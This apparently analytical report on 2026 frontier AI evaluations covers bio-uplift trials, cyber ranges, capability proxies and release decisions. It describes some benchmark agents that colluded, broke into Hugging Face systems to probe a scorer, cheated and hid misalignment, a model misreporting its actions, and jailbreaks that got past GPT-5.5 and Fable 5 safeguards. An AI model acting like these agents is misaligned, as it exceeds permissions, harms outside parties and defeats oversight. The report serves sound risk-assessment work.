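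Experts were also poor at predicting the trial's results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the results were known, what share of each group would complete the core sequence. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology.

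| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the furthest off, although there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Their main error was about how novices would do without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed with the internet alone. A safety framework that uses expert judgement to turn a test score into a level of danger depends on the kind of estimate these experts got wrong.

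### A network without defenders

In cybersecurity, testers can get closer to the real activity because they can build a working network for a model to attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the company's systems to taking them over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A model has to keep a long operation going and use what it found earlier, which puzzles that test one skill at a time don't require.

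AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The Decoder reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges of this kind. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. The larger change is that models now finish regularly, which none did before Mythos Preview.

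The network in AISI's test had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Nobody was defending the range, and a rough calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose they had an independent 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attacker would get past them about 19% of the time (0.95³²), so a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, it would fall only to about 43%. A test without defenders can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

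Other features of the test could make its scores too low. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. A well-funded attacker could pay for more tokens or run many copies at once. So a score from the range could be too high or too low as a prediction of real attacks, depending on the target and the attacker's budget.

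AISI said in its report on Mythos Preview that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Its later Zero Energy simulation, which GPT-6 Astra beat in every completed run, is more realistic in a different way, because testers didn't plant a weakness for models to exploit. But the models again started inside the network. These newer results make it harder to argue that models succeed only because testers plant weaknesses, but they don't show how often a model would get into a defended company's network from outside.

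### A real break-in during a test

A test that went wrong provided some evidence on this question. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the outside world, but some found a way to communicate, and a large group then broke into systems at Hugging Face.

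OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assignment. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to learn something useful to the others.

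METR came to think that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Early coverage, including an article in The Decoder, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had found a shortcut to the answers early on, but wrongly expected OpenAI's scoring to check how they had got them. That mistake was part of the reason they attacked a real company.

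These conclusions about motive are tentative. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data was also missing some of the activity. But the fact that the agents broke into a real company doesn't depend on the investigators' reading of the transcripts.

The incident shows how a modest capability score can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's experiment, never compromised AISI's Zero Energy network. The comparison is loose, because the targets were different and the main model in the break-in was unreleased. Still, a simulation with one agent at a time does not measure what several hundred agents can do when they share their discoveries.

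Earlier evaluations had given some warning. METR had already reported that Sol frequently cheated and tried to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which had recently been published according to The Decoder, had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies. A reader of those results could reasonably have expected OpenAI's agents to cheat and exceed their permissions.

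No published evaluation appears to have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and attack an outside company. A developer that expects individual agents to cheat can throw out the suspicious scores, but if it expects them to cooperate, it has to stop them from reaching each other and watch the whole group.

Testing more agents separately might not have helped. The estimates in the previous section assume independent runs, and these runs weren't independent. If only one agent in 10,000 would think of setting up a way to communicate, an experiment with 20,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of including at least one such agent, and the others would only need to be willing to join. A tester who ran a few hundred properly isolated agents would probably see no attempt to organise and couldn't see how other agents would respond to one.

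The incident's implications for ordinary use are less clear. The agents were trying to pass a test, and much of what they did makes sense only in that setting. A customer's coding assistant usually has no hidden scorer to investigate, but it may have an impossible task, a check to pass and internet access, so the same pressures can arise outside benchmarks.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

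Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. They list as open problems how far developers can rely on such tests when making decisions about risk, and how to include the results in a broader risk model. There is currently little guidance on this, so a developer can publish a score and a decision without explaining how one led to the other.

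To explain how a test result relates to harm outside the test, the developer would have to list the steps between the task and the harm and identify which ones the test covered. The biology trial covered some laboratory skills but not getting the materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. AISI's cyber range started after the attacker had gained access. In both cases, a reader can see which steps are missing and ask whether they would stop a real attacker.

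Results for single steps are also hard to combine. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would become about 2.9 times as likely. But Hong and colleagues, using a statistical model, estimated a figure of 1.32 for their core sequence. The help varied from task to task, and people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others, so their successes aren't independent. A developer who multiplied the results of separate tests could badly misjudge how much AI helps with the whole attack.

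To estimate the last part of the chain, Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were told to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, evidently because they thought that other barriers would remain or that most outbreaks would have nothing to do with AI-assisted novices. These are only opinions, from people who had misjudged the trial itself, but they quantify how much a given result should matter, which developers rarely do when they set thresholds.

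A test also needs a comparison with what people could do without the model. In the biology trial, 69% of the people with AI models succeeded at growing cells, but so did 55% of those using search engines and videos. The first figure would look alarming without the second. Cyber tests often lack such a control group. AISI estimates how long its simulated attack would take an expert, but that doesn't show how much better a criminal would do with Mythos Preview than with the tools they already have. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often do too little to study how much models directly help people, including in cybersecurity.

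The right comparison depends on the decision. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's, helps show whether AI has made attacks easier overall. To find out what holding back a model would prevent, a developer has to compare that model with the best alternative available now, which may be another developer's open-weight model. When a model causes harm on its own initiative, as at Hugging Face, no attacker is choosing between tools, so the relevant measure is simply how often such harm happens.

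The remaining check is to make predictions and compare them with events. An international standard on risk assessment calls for this, as Ziosi and colleagues note, but the data for AI are patchy. Developers publish only limited statistics on how people use their models, and the main public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. OpenAI registered predictions for GPT-5.4 and checked them against real conversations, but the predictions concerned behaviour common enough to count. Nobody can test a forecast of a 0.3% annual chance of a catastrophic outbreak this way, because a year without one would be almost as likely if the true chance were 1%.

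Predictions about smaller and more frequent events would be easier to check. Before release, a developer could state how many times it expects its agents to exceed their permissions in a million sessions, then publish the actual count. If it expected 10 cases and found 200, its test scenarios were missing something, even if nobody was harmed. The count would also have to include internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. The Decoder reports that after that attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with outside researchers. Data from cases with several agents would be especially useful, since Ziosi and colleagues found that most evaluations still examine models in isolation.

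Realistic trials can complement quicker tests, but they are slow. The biology trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. Cost is less of an obstacle, because METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, which is between its figures for two leading biology benchmarks. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using the results to interpret scores on the quicker tests. Developers would then sometimes learn months after a release that a model needed stronger safeguards, which would be too late if they had published its weights.

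## Can compute, perplexity or benchmark indexes stand in for measured capability?

Laboratory trials take months, and even a quick capability evaluation needs a model to test. Regulators and developers have therefore looked for a proxy, an easily measured quantity to use in place of measured capability or risk. A good proxy would be known early, ideally before training starts, and would be hard for developers to change without also changing the danger. Most importantly, it would track the ability that matters for the decision, such as skill at breaking into networks.

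### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a typical language model,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

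Lawmakers chose training compute for practical reasons. A developer can calculate it before training from the planned size of the model and its dataset, and an outsider can roughly check it against the chips and time used. Because computing power is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Models trained with more compute had also usually been more capable. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute on such grounds as the best first filter then available. They proposed that crossing the threshold lead to notification and evaluations, and that the evaluation results, rather than compute, inform which safeguards a model needs.

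The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to match an earlier model falls after t years to

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, or one twenty-seventh as much. A law with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then not cover the newer model, even though it would be just as capable as the models the law was written to cover.

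Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress, g, precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the efficiency gain had reached about fourfold a year.

| Estimate of efficiency gains | Gain per year | Compute that matches a 10²⁵ model after three years |
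|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP |

The highest and lowest figures in the last column differ by a factor of 25, so a regulator who wanted to lower the threshold each year wouldn't know by how much. Ho and colleagues also measured performance by how well models predict text, which leaves out what developers gain from later stages of training.

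Meanwhile, the research group Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs rose four- to fivefold a year, or 64 to 125 times over three years. A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes too high to catch every model of a given ability and too low to single out the most advanced ones. Lowering it would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

Compute can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks, and had applied it to a smaller model. Epoch AI expected the usual pattern to return with GPT-6, so the reversal may have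 been temporary, but a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

A count of training compute also leaves out the compute used to run the model. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, and a user can pay for many attempts and keep the best. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes experiments with repeated attempts on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, each additional percentage point multiplied the number of attempts needed by a roughly constant factor. If ten times as many attempts added 15 points, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as many attempts, with no change in training compute.

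The steep cost limits how far a poor criminal could take this. A state could go much further, at least on tasks like hacking, where retries help most.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considered compute thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She suggested thresholds that move with the distribution of models, and indexes that combine compute with other measures. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, was writing before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and later events have mostly strengthened her side of the argument.

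Still, compute doesn't have to rank models correctly to be useful as a first filter. Many false alarms are acceptable, since they only mean some extra testing for developers. But to avoid missing dangerous models, regulators would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run that once cost $50 million would cost under $2 million after three years, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more developers could afford that, so the filter would be much less useful for exempting small developers.

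### Perplexity

Measuring the result of training, and not the effort that went into it, would avoid the efficiency problem. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a metric of this kind. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text kept out of their training. For a text of n tokens,

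log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this number. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki gave several figures, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

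| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects more new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 started to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, and he wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on perplexity.

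Perplexity meets some of the requirements well. A developer can measure it during pretraining, before anyone has built tools for the model or taught it to follow instructions. It also saturates more slowly than a benchmark, because even the best models are still far from predicting every token. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own perplexity curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also falls over time. He calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

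Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure of capability. Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

The omission of later training, a fault perplexity shares with compute, is the most serious of these problems for safety. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so letting the model reason before it answers doesn't improve the score. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scores only slightly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In that period OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and operate computers, and o3 outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. A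 regulator watching only perplexity would have seen almost none of this. The chart also puts GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5.2 and level with GPT-5.5, a model from 2026.

A limit on perplexity would also be easy to get around. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning. The resulting model might be much more capable, but its score would stay the same because, as Kaplan notes, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

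Perplexity is also only loosely linked to useful abilities. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. A model that predicts the internet well has also learned to predict its common mistakes. Pachocki answers that lower perplexity has led to entirely new abilities, and adds that it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those particular scores.

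The unknown floor makes future scores hard to interpret. If the code has an inherent log-perplexity of 0.6, GPT-4 removed about 21% of GPT-3.5's avoidable error (0.08 of 0.39), and going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about 38% of what is left (0.06 of 0.16). If the floor is 0.4, the same two steps remove 14% and 17%. A regulator who expected equal drops in log-perplexity to bring equal gains in ability could be badly wrong, and nobody can yet say by how much.

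Comparing perplexity between companies' models fails partly because the models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage with the same total error of 270, but one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 270, their average errors per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Taylor and McCoy proposed a correction, the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark. With it, they found that Meta's Llama Scout predicted text much worse than models with far fewer active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token), which is also a reason not to judge a model by its size. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested another solution, dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes.

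Microsoft could compare its model's perplexity directly with OpenAI's because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits the text). It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, which it puts in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of whether Microsoft's finished products can hack as well as Sol, since the comparison was between the models before post-training. Most companies couldn't make the same comparison, because OpenAI would have to share its private code with competitors, who could then train on it, deliberately or not.

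### The bend in OpenAI's curve

To use perplexity as a warning of new abilities, people also need to know how fast it is falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

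Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes only that pretraining still brings gains. The reason the gains sped up is harder to establish. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. On that account, the steep part of the curve is a period of catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to improve on and criticises METR for leaving it out.

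The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, a true improvement from 0.91 to 0.87 would appear as no improvement at all. This could make the curve before 2026 look flatter than it was, but it can't explain the steep fall since, because OpenAI had changed tokenizers long before.

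The test data could be a problem for the later models too. OpenAI acknowledges that the dataset is small, and it consists of one company's code. If newer models trained on more similar code, they would predict the test data better without improving equally at everything else. Testing the same models on several kinds of text would help show whether this happened.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

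The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the main fault of perplexity because it covers finished models, including what they learned in post-training. Epoch AI combines results from about 50 benchmarks for about 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a simple average would reward those that took easy ones. Epoch AI instead assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. On a benchmark with an α of 1, a model that scores 88% is about three units ahead of one that scores 27%.

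The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI first rated GPT-5's capability at 2.7 and, after changing the scale, at 150. A regulator can still use the index to tell which of two models is stronger, but not to set a safety margin, because it doesn't show how much danger ten points represent. The size of the gaps between models also depends partly on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose, and other curves might fit the benchmark scores equally well.

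A single index score also hides differences between abilities. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the index is a fair summary of general performance. But a model could improve in biology and get worse in law with no change in its score, so a developer deciding whether to add biology filters needs the biology result.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. The index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Around the same time, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. These tests separate models more sharply than older ones do, which could explain part of the acceleration.

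The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Many people attributed this to AI helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may just have got the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. The index can't distinguish these explanations, although they have very different implications for how fast the next models will improve.

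Any fault in a benchmark carries over into the index. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model in different harnesses. On a benchmark with an α of 1, Epoch AI's formula would put them more than six units apart, about twice the gap between 27% and 88%. The index's other benchmarks would reduce the error, unless testers used weak harnesses for those too.

The index also comes too late for decisions about training a model, because the model must be built and tested before it has a score. Evaluators can use the index instead of interpreting dozens of separate results, but they still have to run the tests.

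### Revenue and research spending

Revenue is easier to check than compute, perplexity or benchmark indexes because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Some laws combine it with compute to reduce the burden on small developers. Revenue gives a rough idea of how many people a failure could reach and whether the company can afford extensive testing.

Revenue is a poor guide to a particular model's ability. The research model mainly involved in the Hugging Face break-in had earned nothing, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. A company that gives away a model's weights may earn little from the model even if millions of people use it. A large retailer with a simple chatbot has enormous revenue but poses almost none of the dangers that safety frameworks cover.

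Research spending is closer to the source of new abilities and is known earlier. It covers salaries and failed experiments as well as the final training run, so it includes investment in more efficient methods, which a compute threshold could miss. But the same budget can produce very different results. If gw is right, OpenAI spent about two years on research that had little visible effect on its base models, then produced a large gain within months. A competitor that copies the published methods can get much of the benefit without the expense. Salaries and subsidies also differ between countries, and a company can decide which projects to count as AI research.

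Both figures describe a company rather than a model. They can help decide which companies ought to have a safety framework or an audit, but a developer can't use them to judge whether its new model needs stronger filters than the previous one.

### Calibrating a proxy

None of these numbers shows on its own how dangerous a model is. To use a log-perplexity of 0.76 or an index score of 150 as a threshold, someone has to calibrate it by testing what models above and below it can do. The threshold can be no more accurate than those tests.

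Suppose models become able to plan a serious cyberattack at a log-perplexity of 0.82, but testers using a poor harness don't detect the ability until 0.76. A cautious regulator leaves a margin and requires extra safeguards below 0.78. Every model between 0.82 and 0.78 is then dangerous but exempt from the safeguards. Further perplexity measurements, however precise, won't expose the mistake, because the error came from the evaluation. At the rate Cotra and colleagues measured for 2026, the 0.06 error amounts to four to five months of progress.

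Even perfect tests would show only roughly where a dangerous ability emerges, because developers train a limited number of models. If an ability appears in a model that scores 0.76 but was absent from the previous one, which scored 0.80, it could have emerged anywhere in between. The two models also differ in their training data and post-training, so something other than perplexity may explain the new ability. Scores and abilities have both improved over time, and almost any two things that improve over time will be correlated. The best test of the connection is therefore a period when only one of them changed. This happened across OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so the connection did not hold there.

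Calibrating one proxy against another makes the problem worse. METR's time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours, so forecasters have used ECI scores to estimate horizons for newer models. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and concludes that the estimates greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that models can complete. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates implied. The gap is partly due to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark, whereas real research is messier. The ECI estimates inherit this bias because both ECI and METR's time horizons are built from benchmark tasks.

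A weak harness makes a model look less capable than it is, while tidy tasks can make it look more useful than it is. A regulator therefore can't correct a proxy by adding a margin on one side until it knows which error is larger for the ability in question.

Calibration also fails outside the tested range. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Nobody can measure the danger at a score that no tested model has reached. A limit there could still be a sensible precaution, but it would rest on judgement rather than an established link between the score and a harm.

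Propensity is even harder than capability to infer from such proxies. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorisation, and nobody could have learned that from its compute, perplexity or revenue. Two models with the same base can behave very differently after post-training. Safeguards are harder still to infer, since a developer can switch off a filter without changing the model.

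A proxy can still help a developer decide when to test. The developer could run its full set of evaluations each time log-perplexity fell by 0.02, which would be about every seven weeks at the 2026 rate, and after any major change in post-training. If the proxy turned out to be a poor guide, the developer would run some tests unnecessarily or late, but it would still base its decision about the model on the test results.

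## Which releases of 2026 turned on evaluation results, and how?

Between April and September 2026, test results played a large part in five decisions about frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI made four of them, and the US government forced the other. Four of the decisions involved concerns about a model's hacking ability. In the remaining case, OpenAI was concerned about a model that went beyond its instructions and then misreported what it had done.

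### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding software flaws. AISI's tests supported that assessment, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called such warnings "incredible marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter for $100 million. AISI's result is good evidence that the skill was real, because AISI had nothing to sell. It doesn't show that Anthropic was right to hold the model back, and it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a company can profit from an honest warning.

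A restricted release reduces the number of people who use the model and the chance that any of them is malicious, without depending on filters that a clever user might get past. But it does depend on choosing the right partners and keeping everyone else out. Transformer saw a leak concerning Mythos that same month as a sign that Anthropic's security wasn't good enough for that.

The restriction also kept the model from some defenders, and holding back a model that finds flaws leaves some flaws unfixed for longer. Transformer noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview while CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, had no access.

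The tests couldn't show whether holding back a general release did more harm than it prevented. AISI had measured what the model could do to an undefended network. To judge that tradeoff, Anthropic would have needed to know how many attacks a general release would cause and how many flaws defenders would fix first. The tests also didn't show whether good filters could have made a general release safe.

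### GPT-5.5

Later that month, OpenAI decided that filters were enough. According to Transformer, AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and it could also complete the simulated network attack. Transformer judged it about as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, or slightly worse. OpenAI still released a version to everyone. The model was supposed to refuse dangerous cyber requests except from people vetted under a programme called Trusted Access.

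The decision therefore depended on the safeguards, which AISI had broken. In six hours of expert work, its testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards, had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI couldn't properly test that final version, so nobody independent had checked the fix.

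OpenAI needed to know how hard it would be to find a new universal jailbreak after the fix, not just whether the fix blocked known ones, because the next attacker will look for a new one. The published evidence is consistent with the fix making that search either ten or a hundred times as hard. At ten times, the search would take about 60 hours, or a week and a half of one expert's time. At a hundred times, it would take 15 weeks, and most criminals would probably give up or use something else.

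Transformer complained that the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the new safeguards worked, and that OpenAI had no obligation to act on what AISI found. It didn't claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. It accepted that the safeguards might hold, and that OpenAI's monitoring and account bans gave some further protection. An attacker who spends 60 hours probing the filters does risk losing his account.

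### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic also tried a general release behind filters. It launched two products built on the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including those on its staff, from both models. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

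The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The Trump administration treated this as a matter of national security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models to get past the guardrails against malicious use. The article describes a fear of what attackers might do with the bypass, not an actual attack. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

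Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, it complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company argued that no frontier developer could release anything if every company had to withdraw a model over a narrow jailbreak.

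To support this, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models over the next two weeks. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, an attacker who used the bypass to get these results could have got them from other models.

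Anthropic also explained why a harmless request could count as a breach. It trains classifiers to block dangerous requests and, as a safety margin, sets them to block many that are probably innocent. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who gets past the classifier may therefore get only routine answers to requests inside the margin. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as this kind of breach.

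The comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the same prompts would have produced on harder code, where Fable 5's full ability might have made a difference. One successful bypass proves that a safeguard can be evaded, but not how widely. Anthropic's strongest evidence on that point is that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had together attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

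An official who had just heard of the bypass on 12 June wouldn't have had the comparison with weaker models. A short suspension can be reasonable on weak evidence if the possible harm is large enough. But the disruption was also large, since Anthropic put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions, and the order didn't match the danger well. Nationality doesn't predict well who will misuse a model. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users were supposed to have access to its cyber skills, so a flaw in Fable's filters was no new reason to cut them off.

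On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models, to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access to it on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. So the new classifier probably made little difference to what an attacker could learn about those flaws, though it may have stopped people from building on the technique.

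Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI judged the old safeguards that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the order, but this account of its conclusions comes from Anthropic.

Politics may have mattered as well. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The Amazon report started the episode, but it's hard to know whether the same report about another company's model would have had the same result.

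Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score low on at least the first two criteria. No government withdrew GPT-5.5, although the jailbreak AISI found in it would by definition have scored high for the kinds of attack it helped with. It would probably also have scored high for taking users beyond existing tools, because few other models then available to the public could do as much.

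### GPT-6 Astra

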